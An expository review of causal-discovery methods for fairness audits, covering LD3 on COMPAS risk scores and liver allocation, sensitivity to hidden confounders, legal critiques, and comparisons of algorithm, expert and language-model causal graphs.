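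The trained model reached an AUC of 0.829, where 1 means ranking every high earner above every low earner and 0.5 is chance. A model without fairness constraints reached 0.874. The measure of unfairness fell from 0.030 to 0.014. Two earlier methods based on graphs over single variables both scored 0.015 on unfairness, so the new method's advantage on this dataset was mainly in accuracy. Chikahara needed a detailed graph of the Adult data to calculate unfairness and took one from previous work, because the true graph is unknown. The method also assumes that there are no unmeasured confounders, and clustering the measured variables does not relax this assumption.

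### Recording the disagreement

Zanna and colleagues treat the disagreement between graphs as a finding that an audit should report. They are concerned with what they call causal authority, the weight an institution gives to a causal explanation when it assigns responsibility or approves a system. A data scientist may know that a missing arrow depends on the choice of algorithm and columns, but a compliance department that later receives the result may take it to mean that race has no effect.

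Their principle of causal humility has four requirements. An audit should disclose the assumptions and omissions that could change its conclusion. It should leave the conclusion open to challenge if other defensible graphs would lead to a different one. It should accept "unresolved" as a legitimate result. The authority of a claim, and the action an institution takes on it, should be in proportion to the evidence. This last requirement still allows action when evidence is weak, since uncertainty about a serious possible harm may be a reason to restrict a system until someone has investigated further.

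To put the principle into practice, they propose a Causal Card, a short document that accompanies an audit from the analysts to the people who act on it. The card has six parts:

- the decision and the exact fairness claim under examination
- the graph or graphs, and how the analysts obtained them
- the important assumptions and omissions
- whether the finding survives under other plausible graphs
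- the status of the claim, which may be stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved
- what the institution decided to do

Zanna and colleagues filled in a card for their Adult graphs. It lists the missing mechanisms, such as inherited wealth and unequal access to education, and variables with more than one defensible interpretation, such as occupation and marital status. It also records what each algorithm found. They classify the result as "assumption-sensitive / unresolved" because no path from a protected attribute to salary is fully directed in all three graphs, and they advise against using any single graph to claim that a discriminatory path does or does not exist.

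The status applies to a particular claim rather than the whole graph, so a card can be more useful than this example suggests. An auditor could divide the 2023 Adult results into separate claims. Every graph gave women a lower probability of high income because of their sex, so the direction of the total effect was stable across the algorithms. The split of that effect into discriminatory and explained parts was sensitive to the arrow between sex and age. Whether sex had a direct effect remained unresolved, particularly when the 2026 graphs are included. The card could also state beside each number that the analysis assumed no hidden confounders, since a reader could not learn this from the width of an interval.

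Someone must still decide which graphs are plausible enough to include on a card. Zanna and colleagues offer no general rule for this, and they do not claim that their own three graphs are equally credible. If analysts include every graph an algorithm returns, they may preserve a disagreement that a little background knowledge would resolve, such as whether age causes sex. Zanna and colleagues also warn that institutions may play down the uncertainty when they want to approve a system and emphasise it when they want to postpone a remedy. The team has not yet tested whether auditors and managers would understand the cards, or whether the cards would change any decisions.

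## Court risk scores and liver transplants: searching only for a direct effect

An auditor who only wants to know whether race directly affects a decision doesn't need a graph of everything else. In the Adult data, much of the instability came from arrows such as the one between sex and age, neither of which is the outcome. Maasch and colleagues designed an algorithm called local discovery for direct discrimination (LD3), which skips such arrows and searches only for the parents of the outcome. If the protected attribute is one of those parents, it has a direct effect.

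They applied LD3 to the allocation of donor livers, where it returned a direct effect of sex, and to COMPAS, the software US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, where it returned a direct effect of race. The developer of COMPAS has published a description of what goes into the score, which gives outsiders a rare chance to check what a reported direct effect means.

### How LD3 sorts the variables

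LD3 starts with the protected attribute X, the outcome Y and a set of other variables whose roles are unknown. Suppose an auditor studies the effect of sex on pay with a file that also records eye colour, first name, experience, degree and job grade. Sex affects both job grade and pay, a degree affects pay only by leading to a higher grade, and men and women have equal experience. The algorithm then works as follows:

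1. It discards variables that are independent of both X and Y, such as eye colour.
2. It discards variables that are associated with Y but become independent of it given X. First names predict pay because they reveal sex, but among women the name makes no difference.
3. It sets aside variables that are independent of X overall but associated with X given Y. Experience is one. If women are paid less, a woman who earns as much as a man probably has more experience than he does.
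4. It tests whether each remaining variable is still associated with Y given X, the variables set aside in step 3 and all the others that remain. Job grade passes and the degree drops out.
5. It runs a similar test on the variables from step 3 and keeps those that influence Y directly, such as experience.
6. It tests whether X and Y are independent given the parents found in step 4. If they are still associated, X is a parent of Y.

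LD3 runs at most five tests per variable, plus one in step 6, so the total grows in proportion to the number of variables, while the number of tests in PC can grow exponentially. On the liver data, which had 16 variables besides sex and the outcome, LD3 ran at most 75 tests and PC ran between about 36,000 and 73,000. PC still finished in under ten minutes, so the time saved matters little for a dataset of this size. The greater benefit is probably that running fewer tests gives LD3 fewer chances to make a mistake.

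LD3 can still miss parents when data are scarce. On data simulated from a model of Tuscan grape production, it found 95 percent of the true parents from 1,000 records but only 55 percent from 250. PC found 21 percent from 1,000 records.

### Measuring the effect

The answer from step 6 is called the structural direct criterion. It equals 1 if X is a parent of Y and 0 if it isn't. To measure the effect, Maasch and colleagues use the controlled direct effect, the average change in the outcome if we changed X while holding the mediators at a fixed value m:

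CDE(m) = E[Y | do(x, m)] − E[Y | do(x*, m)]

Here E is an average, x and x* are the two values of X under comparison, and do(x, m) is an intervention that sets X to x and the mediators to m. In the linear example with sex, occupation and income, the controlled direct effect is 1 in every job grade. In real data it may differ between grades, so they average it over the values of the mediators, weighting each value by its share of the population:

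WCDE = Σ CDE(m) · P(m)

This weighted controlled direct effect can be zero even when there is discrimination. Suppose half the employees are in senior grades, where men earn 2 more than women, and half are in junior grades, where men earn 2 less. The two effects average to zero even though sex affects everyone's pay. The structural criterion could detect this pattern, because sex and pay remain associated within each grade.

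The weighted effect requires fewer untestable assumptions than other measures of direct effects, but it doesn't generally divide a total effect into direct and indirect parts. LD3 also cannot distinguish mediators from confounders among the parents it finds. An auditor who uses LD3 therefore cannot tell how much of a gap is indirect and how much is spurious.

### Two conditions that do most of the work

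LD3 requires two conditions in addition to faithfulness and the absence of cycles. The first is that the outcome doesn't affect any other measured variable. An auditor can usually ensure this by dropping every variable recorded after the decision. For example, when the outcome was the risk score, Maasch and colleagues removed the column showing whether the person later reoffended.

The second condition is that the data include every parent of the outcome. Hidden variables elsewhere in the graph are allowed, so this condition is weaker than PC's assumption that there are no hidden common causes, but it is still a strong assumption to make about a court or a hospital.

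If both conditions hold, the auditor could answer the yes-or-no question without any discovery algorithm. An outcome with no measured effects is independent of every other variable given its parents. A single test of whether X and Y are associated given all the other columns would therefore show whether X is a parent of Y. Maasch and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting for every column would be valid, but object that it makes the estimate less precise (the variance was about eight to ten times higher in one simulation) and doesn't show which variables a new policy could target. LD3 helps with both problems, but most of the causal information comes from the two conditions.

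A further simulation tested how the estimate changes when the second condition fails. The true direct effect was 1.25. Hiding variables that did not directly affect the outcome left the estimate at 1.25. Hiding one of the outcome's parents raised the estimate to about 1.7 in two cases and barely changed it in two others.

*Local Markov Equivalence for PC-style Local Causal Discovery* (2025) introduces LocPC, a more cautious algorithm for the same task. LocPC also searches near the variables of interest, but it returns a graph representing every local structure consistent with the test results. An auditor can use this graph to check whether the data are enough to identify a controlled direct effect.

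### Race, risk scores and reoffending

The COMPAS data come from Broward County, Florida, where the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people screened in 2013 and 2014. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) explains that most defendants answer a questionnaire when they are booked into jail, and the software turns the answers into scores. In 61 percent of cases, the scores correctly predicted whether someone would reoffend. ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled higher risk but not reoffend.

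Maasch and colleagues analysed 6,150 of these people, 3,696 Black and 2,454 white. They studied the general risk score (1 to 10) and whether the person reoffended within two years. They ran each analysis with three significance thresholds for the independence tests, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.05.

LD3 identified race as a parent of the risk score at every threshold. The average score was 5.4 for Black defendants and 3.7 for white defendants, a gap of 1.6 points. The estimated direct effect was between 0.66 and 0.70 points. PC and the earlier local method LDECC also found a direct effect at every threshold.

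The results for actual reoffending were different. In the records, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. The table gives each method's estimate of the direct effect of race, as a difference in probability.

| Threshold | LD3 | PC | LDECC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.003 (p = 0.87) | 0.058 (p < 0.001) | 0.012 (p = 0.45) |
| 0.01 | 0.007 (p = 0.68) | 0.059 (p < 0.001) | 0.006 (p = 0.69) |
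| 0.05 | 0.005 (p = 0.77) | 0.004 (p = 0.80) | 0.082 (p < 0.001) |

The LD3 estimates were all close to zero, although their confidence intervals extended from about −3 to almost 4 percentage points. The structural criterion was less stable. It was 0 at the strictest threshold and 1 at the other two, so an auditor who relied on it alone would have reported a direct effect of race on reoffending at those two.

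The larger numbers in the other columns come from incomplete adjustment. At the two stricter thresholds, PC adjusted only for previous convictions and found an effect of nearly 6 percentage points. At 0.05 it also adjusted for age and sex, and the effect disappeared. Black defendants in the data were five years younger on average, and younger people reoffend more. LDECC at 0.05 adjusted for age and sex but not for previous convictions.

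*Achieving non-discrimination in data release* (2016) states the general rule that a comparison within subgroups measures direct discrimination only if the variables that define the subgroups block every other route between the attribute and the decision. A comparison within any other subgroups can neither prove discrimination nor rule it out.

Together, the two LD3 results could support a complaint whether or not race is a cause of the score. Among people of similar age and criminal record, Black defendants received higher scores but did not reoffend detectably more often. A defence lawyer could use this comparison without mentioning causal graphs. It could still be challenged, because the intervals allow for a modest difference in reoffending and the records contain only offences that came to official attention.

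### Is race an input to COMPAS?

Race does not appear in the formula published by Northpointe, the software's developer, although the arrow from race to the score seems to show that the software treats otherwise identical defendants differently because of their race. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) set out the formula in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. A raw score is a weighted sum of the defendant's current age, age at first arrest and several subscales built from the questionnaire. The general risk score uses subscales for criminal involvement, substance abuse, and vocational and educational problems.

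Sex is more visible in the wider assessment. Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) counts 41 scales, of which 16 measure needs specific to women. Those 16 are not part of the risk formula.

Most of what the formula does use is missing from the public data. Rudin and colleagues matched the questionnaire items against the ProPublica files and county court records:

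| Subscale of the general risk score | Items in the questionnaire | Items available |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 | 4 |
| Substance abuse | 10 | 0 |
| Vocational and educational | 12 | 0 |

So 22 of the 26 items are unavailable, including one on how hard the defendant finds it to get a job that pays more than the minimum wage. LD3's second condition, that the data include every parent of the outcome, therefore fails for the risk score.

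A hypothetical calculation shows how this could create the arrow. Suppose that reporting difficulty in finding work adds 2 points to the score, and that among defendants of the same age and criminal record, 50 percent of Black defendants and 15 percent of white defendants report it. The average score is then 2 × 0.35 = 0.7 points higher for Black defendants, almost exactly the direct effect that LD3 estimated. Race is not an input to the software and influences the score through employment, but the graph shows a direct arrow because the data lack a column for employment.

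LD3's result for the current charge also suggests that the missing answers matter. LD3 made the severity of the charge a parent of the score at every threshold, but Rudin and colleagues report that the scores do not take current charges into account. In their example, a man charged with kidnapping who had no earlier offences received the lowest possible score. We would expect LD3 to draw an arrow from the charge to the score anyway if the charge were associated with unrecorded answers about drugs or work.

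Maasch and colleagues warn that unobserved variables might explain some of the effect. They tested LD3 by checking whether it recovered inputs that the developer had described, such as juvenile delinquency, and it did, which PC and LDECC failed to do. But the same check is evidence against LD3's result for the current charge, and probably against its result for race.

Imprecise columns could also produce the arrow. Maasch and colleagues used age categories, but Rudin and colleagues estimate that the raw score falls by 0.056 for each year of age up to 33 and more slowly after that, so defendants in the same category can have quite different scores because of age alone. Poorly measured mediators can create false direct effects in the same way.

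The remaining possibility is that the documentation is wrong, and it does seem to be wrong about age. It describes age's effect as a straight line, but Rudin and colleagues found that the lowest scores at each age follow a bent line. They cannot confirm the error without access to the software. Because the formula is secret, an auditor also cannot prove that the software ignores race, even though race is not a documented input.

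Rudin and colleagues went further and argued that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. They subtracted the estimated contribution of age from the raw score and trained four types of model to predict the remainder. Including race hardly improved the predictions. For boosted decision trees, it reduced the typical error from 0.520 to 0.506.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because accounting for a constant difference between two groups does little to reduce the prediction error for individuals. If 60 percent of the defendants are Black and race adds a constant amount to the score, an improvement of this size corresponds to a gap of about 0.24 on the raw scale. On the same study's age curve, that gap is equivalent to being about four years younger. The other three models imply gaps of around 0.2. The two studies may be describing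 the same moderate difference between Black and white defendants, reported as a direct effect in one and as weak dependence in the other.

### How strong would a hidden variable have to be?

Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a hidden variable's influence would have to be to change the conclusion, instead of assuming that there are no hidden variables. In the simplest case, the error in the estimated direct effect equals the hidden variable's effect on the outcome multiplied by the difference in how common the variable is between otherwise similar members of the two groups.

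The COMPAS estimate of 0.69 points would disappear if a hidden characteristic were 20 percentage points more common among Black defendants and added 3.5 points to the score. If it were 50 percentage points more common, it would need to add only 1.4 points. A single questionnaire item would have to be very influential to do this, but 22 missing items could do it together. Adjusting for age and criminal record reduced the gap from 1.63 to 0.69 points, so the missing items would need to explain about three quarters as much of the gap as those variables did.

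The arithmetic is the same whether the hidden variable is a mediator or a confounder, but that part of the gap is an effect of race only if the variable is a mediator.

More elaborate methods apply this reasoning to whole causal models. In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) study models in which each variable is a possibly non-linear function of its parents plus noise. The auditor specifies an amount of hidden confounding, and the method finds the largest difference between a predictor that is counterfactually fair under this confounding and one built as if there were none. It computes this difference with a series of exact formulas when the confounding involves only two variables, and searches for it numerically when there are more.

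They found that hidden confounding made counterfactually fair predictors less fair. Even when the confounding was strong, these predictors lost less fairness than ones that used all the features, or all except the protected attribute. An imperfect causal model can therefore be better than none for building a predictor. That isn't enough for an audit, because the auditor may have to determine whether a particular effect exists.

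*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) later extends the approach with a framework based on neural networks, and *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) brings causal sensitivity analysis to fair machine learning more generally. Someone must still decide how much hidden confounding is plausible. For COMPAS, the list of missing items gives auditors something specific to debate, which they rarely have.

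### Sex and liver transplants

Far more people in the United States need a donor liver than can receive one. The national waiting list ranks patients by criteria such as medical urgency, compatibility and location. Urgency depends largely on a score called MELD (model for end-stage liver disease). Maasch and colleagues examined whether sex directly affected who received a liver. They chose two periods when the allocation policy was stable, using records of 21,101 adults from 2017 to 2019 and 22,807 from 2020 to 2022.

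LD3 found a direct effect of sex in both periods and at both thresholds. The effect was between 2.5 and 3.3 percentage points, compared with an unadjusted 4.9 points in the earlier period. In every analysis, the parents included the initial MELD score, age, region and whether the patient had an active exception, all of which the policy takes into account. They also included weight, diagnosis, education and ethnicity.

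PC and LDECC both found a direct effect of sex, but many of their other results made little sense. PC's output had arrows from weight to sex, height to sex, blood type to age, and education to height. LDECC's output showed receiving a liver as a cause of other variables in the file, even though those variables were recorded when the patient joined the list. In the earlier period, the only parents PC found besides sex were education and blood type at one threshold, and it found none besides sex at the other, so it missed the MELD score at both.

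These errors are good reasons to distrust the graphs, but the comparison makes LD3 look better than it should. LD3 assumes that the outcome comes last, while PC evidently had no rule against arrows into sex. Giving PC a few constraints from background knowledge would have excluded the most absurd results. PC would still have had trouble finding the MELD score, and that failure matters more for the estimate.

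The MELD formula did not include sex until July 2023, after both periods, so the official formula cannot be the source of a direct effect, as with COMPAS. But a direct effect could arise in more places here, because doctors and transplant centres make decisions about individual patients, and some might treat women differently.

The effect could also come from missing data. Maasch and colleagues used facts recorded at registration, so no variable was an effect of the transplant. But a patient's condition changes during the wait, and livers are allocated according to current urgency. If men and women with the same initial score deteriorate at different rates, the graph will show a direct effect of sex. A hidden variable that was 20 percentage points more common in one sex would explain the largest estimate if it changed the chance of a transplant by 16.5 percentage points. A better test would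 include the latest measurements before each decision.

LD3 could also miss a real disparity here. If the MELD formula understated how ill women were, they would wait longer than equally ill men, but the whole effect would pass through the MELD score, a measured mediator. Comparing men and women with the same score would hide the disparity. An audit that searches only for a direct effect can therefore find no unfairness in a system whose main measure of need is biased.

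### Can race or sex be a cause?

Some critics argue that the whole exercise rests on a mistaken idea of race and sex. In a 2018 article, the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objected to defining discrimination as the effect of changing a person's race and nothing else. She argues that race is a social category made up of shared meanings, expectations and unequal treatment, so it cannot be switched while the rest of the person stays the same. If we remove all of these to isolate the effect of "race alone", only skin colour remains, and a court would have no reason to respond to it.

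Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann later applied the objection to causal graphs. An arrow from sex to choice of department treats the two as separate things, with sex causing the choice. They argue that some of the features drawn as effects of sex are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a particular society. If so, an intervention on sex that leaves the other equations unchanged is not well defined, and the division into direct and indirect effects is meaningless.

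One response is to change what the decision-maker perceives. *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) gives the example of sending employers two equivalent résumés with different names. The cause is now the employer's belief about the applicant, so nobody has to imagine a different person. This answers the objection well when a human reads an application. It doesn't help much with COMPAS, because the software uses only its inputs and race is apparently not among them.

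Another response, from Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, is that biological sex is effectively assigned at random at birth, so a simple comparison of men and women can estimate its total effect. This argument does not apply to race, which depends on ancestry. Even for sex, it applies only to a whole population. Patients on a liver waiting list are already seriously ill, and men and women may have become ill for different reasons.

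In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) treat selection of this kind as a general problem for causal fairness. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua use university admissions as an example. A woman who applies for a technical subject despite social expectations may be more motivated than the average male applicant. If so, comparing men and women in the same department means comparing people who differ in motivation as well as gender.

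The objection about social meaning is strongest against the mediators in these audits. LD3 compares Black and white defendants with the same number of previous convictions. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, the same number may reflect less criminal behaviour by the Black defendant. A defender of causal graphs could add policing as another variable, which seems right when the data exist. They usually don't, and the critics would say that no list of variables could ever be complete.

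An auditor can report that two groups with similar records received different scores without resolving this dispute. The dispute matters when the auditor also claims that race caused the difference, or that a certain share of it was direct.

### Direct effects and direct discrimination in law

*A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) defines direct discrimination as the effect along the arrow from the protected attribute to the decision. If a court accepted this definition, finding that arrow would almost settle the case.

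But an arrow in a causal graph is direct only relative to the columns in the dataset, while a legal judgment depends on how someone made a decision. If COMPAS penalises people who struggle to find work, the public data show a direct effect of race because they have no column for that difficulty. A lawyer would more naturally treat COMPAS's question about work as a neutral practice with unequal consequences, which the user of the software could try to justify. Adding the missing column would make the effect indirect in the graph with no change to the software.

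The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. If a manager refuses to promote women but pays everyone in the same grade equally, the effect of sex on pay is entirely indirect in a graph of sex, grade and pay. The refusal to promote women is still direct discrimination, and an audit with pay as the outcome would miss it. To find it, the auditor would have to rerun the analysis with promotion as the outcome.

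Courts often use a "but-for" test to decide whether the harm would have occurred without the alleged cause. The test seems to describe a causal effect, but it doesn't specify what should stay the same in the imagined alternative, such as whether a Black defendant would have had the same job history if he had been white. If he would have, the test resembles a direct effect. If not, it resembles a total effect. The COMPAS score could pass the direct-effect version and fail the total-effect version.

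According to Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, courts have applied the test differently in cases about algorithms. In *State v. Loomis* (Wisconsin Supreme Court, 2016), a defendant argued that his COMPAS assessment was gender-biased. The court could not practically take the software apart, so it relied on general expert opinion about how well the software worked. The causal question became whether the judge would have reached the same decision without the score, and the court paid less attention to how gender influenced the score itself.

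Better access to evidence would help more than a better discovery algorithm. A proposed European Union directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, would have let victims request evidence from the developers and users of high-risk systems. But Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua note that the directive covered only evidence of compliance with technical standards, such as the duty to provide human oversight. Claimants would not have received the code or the information needed for a causal analysis. For COMPAS, the most useful disclosure would be the exact formula and each defendant's answers to the 22 missing questions.

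## Heart-failure records: discovered graphs against those of experts and language models

An auditor who discovers a causal graph from hospital data has no true graph to check it against, but can use one drawn by a specialist as a substitute. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, compared discovered and specialist-drawn graphs using the records of 299 heart-failure patients.

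The file has 13 variables. Six describe the patient (sex, age, smoking, anaemia, diabetes and high blood pressure), five are medical measurements, and the other two are the length of follow-up and whether the patient died. The measurements include serum creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail, and ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. Sex is the protected attribute and death is the outcome.

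Nagesh and colleagues used one medical expert and the published literature to draw a reference graph, which connects 27 of the 78 possible pairs of variables. They then ran PC, FCI, GES and a version of LiNGAM on the data. The last column below gives the number of correct lines expected if an algorithm had placed the same number of lines at random.

| Algorithm | Lines found | Also in the expert's graph | Precision | Recall | Expected by chance |
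|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 11 | 7 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 3.8 |
| FCI | 11 | 7 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 3.8 |
| GES | 7 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 2.4 |
| LiNGAM | 13 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 4.5 |

Precision is the share of an algorithm's lines that the expert also drew, and recall is the share of the expert's 27 lines that the algorithm found. Most of the lines the algorithms drew were in the expert's graph, but even LiNGAM missed 17 of the expert's lines.

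### Comparing the graphs with chance

Eleven lines placed at random would match about 3.8 of the lines in the expert's graph (11 × 27/78), and PC matched 7. Random placement would match at least 7 about 3.5 percent of the time. For LiNGAM's 10 matches, the figure is below 0.1 percent. Both algorithms therefore matched the expert more often than chance would easily explain, though PC's margin is modest.

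This kind of comparison is a negative control. In 2024, Anne Helby Petersen called for researchers to use such controls when evaluating discovery algorithms, and *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) gives a procedure for simulations. For each simulated dataset, the researcher counts the arrows in the discovered graph and draws a random graph with the same number of arrows. The researcher then calculates the fraction of datasets in which the random graph has no more errors than the discovered one.

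The number of arrows has to match because some scores favour very sparse or very dense graphs. One score in the heart-failure study has this problem. It counts both missing and false lines as errors, which gives PC 24 errors and LiNGAM 20. An algorithm that returned no lines would make 27 errors, while one that placed 11 lines at random would make about 30.

Beating chance is also easy. Causally connected variables are usually correlated, so a program that joined the most strongly correlated pairs would probably do it too. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) instead measures how many of the records generated from a discovered graph resemble the real data. On the Adult dataset, PC had a success rate of 40 percent, and GES did much better. But this test cannot establish the direction of an arrow. The two opposite sets of equations for sex, occupation and income in the first section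 generate identical data, so both would pass.

The heart-failure scores don't account for the direction of arrows. An algorithm that drew an arrow from smoking to sex would get full credit as long as the expert had connected the two. An algorithm could therefore match all 27 of the expert's connections and still give the wrong split between indirect and spurious effects.

### What the choice of graph did to the fairness estimates

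Nagesh and colleagues sorted the variables into mediators and confounders twice, first using the expert's graph and then using FCI's. The estimated direct effect of sex on death changed from −6.88 percent to +3.17 percent, and the indirect effect changed from −4.48 percent to +5.03 percent. The spurious effect was small and negative with both graphs.

Of the mediators in the expert's graph, only ejection fraction remained a mediator in FCI's. The others became confounders, so their contributions moved from the indirect effect to the spurious effect, as age's did in the census data when the arrow between sex and age was reversed. Some of this relabelling may not reflect a causal finding, because FCI left some variables unconnected and the standard fairness model has no group for variables that play no role.

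The data are too noisy to support the reversal of both signs. Under the expert's graph, the standard deviations of the direct and indirect effects were above 39 percent, about four times the difference between the two direct effects. Nagesh and colleagues call these estimates unreliable. The standard deviations under the FCI graph were below 10 percent, but that doesn't make the graph more accurate, because there is less to estimate in a model with one mediator than in a model with many.

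The contribution of ejection fraction changed less, from 3.59 percent to 2.41 percent. Each variable's contribution also depends on the order in which the calculation handles the variables. The study shows that the choice of graph changes which variables count as mediators, but 299 patients are too few to establish how much this affects the estimated effect of sex.

### How good is the expert's graph?

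The reference graph is itself open to doubt. It contains cycles, which all four algorithms assume do not exist. The cycles may well be medically correct. In the reasoning behind the graph, a weak heart can damage the kidneys, kidney disease can cause anaemia, and anaemia makes the heart work harder. But none of the algorithms could have returned a cycle, so some of the disagreement was inevitable.

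The role of follow-up time is also questionable. The column records how long the hospital monitored each patient, and monitoring ends when a patient dies, so a patient who died after ten days has a short follow-up because of the death. If the expert's graph has an arrow from follow-up to death, it probably points the wrong way for this column. Nagesh and colleagues cite evidence that patients without regular follow-up are more likely to die, but the column doesn't record whether follow-up was regular.

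A second expert might have drawn a different graph. *Constructing Causal Life-Course Models* (2023) compared two experts' graphs with the output of a version of PC that uses the order in which events happened. The data covered a group of Danish men from 1953 to 2017. The algorithm recovered some of the experts' arrows, especially those in which the experts had high confidence. Most of the arrows that only the algorithm had proposed seemed plausible on later inspection. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because people can usually think of a reason why one event in a life might have led to another.

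An expert and an algorithm can also agree because of constraints the expert imposes. In *Metabolic syndrome and liver fibrosis in nondiabetic MASLD*, a study of fatty liver disease, researchers used PC to check a graph of ten variables. Without background knowledge, PC made statin use and several liver measurements causes of age. It also reversed the arrow that mattered most to the researchers, from metabolic syndrome to a liver-scarring score called FIB-4. Forbidding arrows into age and sex did not correct the reversal. PC produced the researchers' arrow only after they also forbade arrows out of FIB-4, on the grounds that the score is calculated from age, two liver enzymes and the platelet count. They acknowledge that the earlier reversal reflected the behaviour of the search and gave no evidence about the true direction, so the later agreement must not be evidence about it either.

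### Knowledge that every fairness audit has

The fairness question itself provides some background knowledge. In *Combining Fairness and Causal Graphs to Advance Both*, Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt encode this knowledge as three tiers, with sensitive variables such as sex first, the target last and all other variables in between.

They tested the tiers on data simulated from eight known graphs, with 5 to 37 variables. They drew samples of 500, 1,000 and 10,000 records and repeated each experiment 30 times. Besides PC and LiNGAM, they used hill climbing, which changes one arrow at a time until the fit score stops improving. The table shows correct and wrong arrows as percentages of the number of arrows in the true graph.

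| Algorithm | Correct, without tiers | Correct, with tiers | Wrong, without tiers | Wrong, with tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 54 | 55 | 33 | 22 |
| Hill climbing | 58 | 73 | 38 | 19 |
| LiNGAM | 52 | 69 | 98 | 68 |

PC gained least because this version applied the tiers only at the end, to lines it had not yet oriented, whereas hill climbing excluded arrows that violated the tiers throughout its search. The gains may be smaller on real data, where the tiers could be wrong. Here they were certain to be correct, because the researchers chose sensitive variables with no causes in the true graph and targets with no effects.

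Correct tiers can even create a false direct effect when a variable is missing. Cohausz and colleagues give the example of a professor who marks women down in one course. Motivation affects students' grades in that course and in a second course, which has fair marking. The following equations are one version of the example:

First grade = Motivation − 2·Woman + noise

Second grade = Motivation + noise

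Let motivation and the noise in the first equation both have variance 1. Sex has no effect on the second grade. But if the file does not record motivation, the best linear prediction is

Second grade = 0.5·First grade + 1·Woman

A woman with the same first grade as a man is probably more motivated, since she earned it despite the professor. Without tiers, hill climbing could fit the data by drawing arrows to the first grade from both sex and the second grade. That graph is wrong, but it correctly shows that sex has no effect on the second grade. With tiers, the second grade cannot cause anything, so the algorithm has to add an arrow from sex to the second grade. An auditor would then report a direct effect of +1 for women and an indirect effect of −1 through the first course, when neither exists. FCI could avoid this mistake by drawing a double-headed arrow between the grades.

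Hill climbing was also poor at detecting opposing effects of this kind in the simulations. Even with the tiers, it correctly classified only about 35 percent of the sensitive variables involved.

### Asking a language model about each pair

The three tiers do not determine the arrows among the variables in the middle, such as education, occupation and working hours. People know a lot about these variables, and much of that knowledge is in the text that language models are trained on. Several research groups have therefore used language models to supply the missing arrows.

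Zanna and Sano (2025), in *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, combine a language model's answers with statistics from the data. Their program first asks the model which variables have no causes among the others. It then chooses further questions by active learning, which means that it tries to ask the most informative question next. Each pair of variables receives a score:

Score = w₁ · (MI + PCorr)/2 + w₂ · confidence + w₃ · 1.5/(1 + times asked)

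MI is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about the other. PCorr is partial correlation, the linear association that remains after adjusting for other variables. The confidence term comes from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its earlier answer, and the w's are adjustable weights. For the pair with the highest score, the program asks the model whether one variable causes the other. If the answer is yes, the program adds an arrow unless it would complete a cycle. It stops when it reaches a limit on questions or the scores fall below a threshold.

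In this formula, all pairs that the program has not yet asked about have the same last term and a default confidence, so the statistics alone determine the order of first questions. The statistics do not affect the answers, however. If the model's answer is that sex causes income, the program adds that arrow no matter how weak the association is in the data, unless the arrow would create a cycle.

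Zanna and Sano tested the method on simulated data with the variable names of the Adult dataset. The true graph had 15 variables and 28 arrows, including direct arrows from sex and race to income. They added measurement errors and a hidden variable, representing social privilege, that affected education, capital gains and working hours. The main results were:

| Method | Arrows drawn | Precision | Recall |
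|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 33 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| GES | 44 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Language model, every pair | 69 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| Zanna and Sano | 17 | 0.79 | 0.46 |

Their method was also the only one to find both direct arrows to income without adding a false one from age. The two simpler ways of questioning a language model added the false arrow, and PC and GES missed both true ones.

This result is less impressive than it looks. Zanna and Sano tried 200 settings for each dataset and kept the one whose graph came closest to the true graph. An auditor can't do this, because the true graph is what they are trying to find. The simulated labour market was also extreme. In the noisy version, only people with code 0 for both sex and race, apparently white men, could have a high income.

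*Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring* (Zanna and Sano, 2025), an earlier version of the work, used GPT-4 on the real Adult data. The method found one direct path from a sensitive attribute to income and no indirect paths, and it missed race entirely. Asking GPT-4 about every pair of variables produced three direct paths and 401 indirect ones. The estimated total effect was 0.008 with the first graph and 0.389 with the second, so how one questions a language model can matter as much as the choice of algorithm did in earlier studies of these data.

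### Asking for whole graphs

Questions about single pairs give a language model no chance to notice that its answers do not fit together. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, ask for complete graphs instead. Their procedure, GoT-CD, has five steps:

1. The language model receives the names and descriptions of the variables and proposes three complete graphs.
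2. An ordinary program scores them, rewarding graphs that have no cycles and a reasonable number of arrows, and keeps the best two.
3. The model merges these two, using only arrows that appear in at least one of them.
4. The model edits the result, deleting arrows with weak justification and adding any that are clearly missing.
5. The program removes any remaining cycles, giving priority to arrows that appeared in more of the original proposals.

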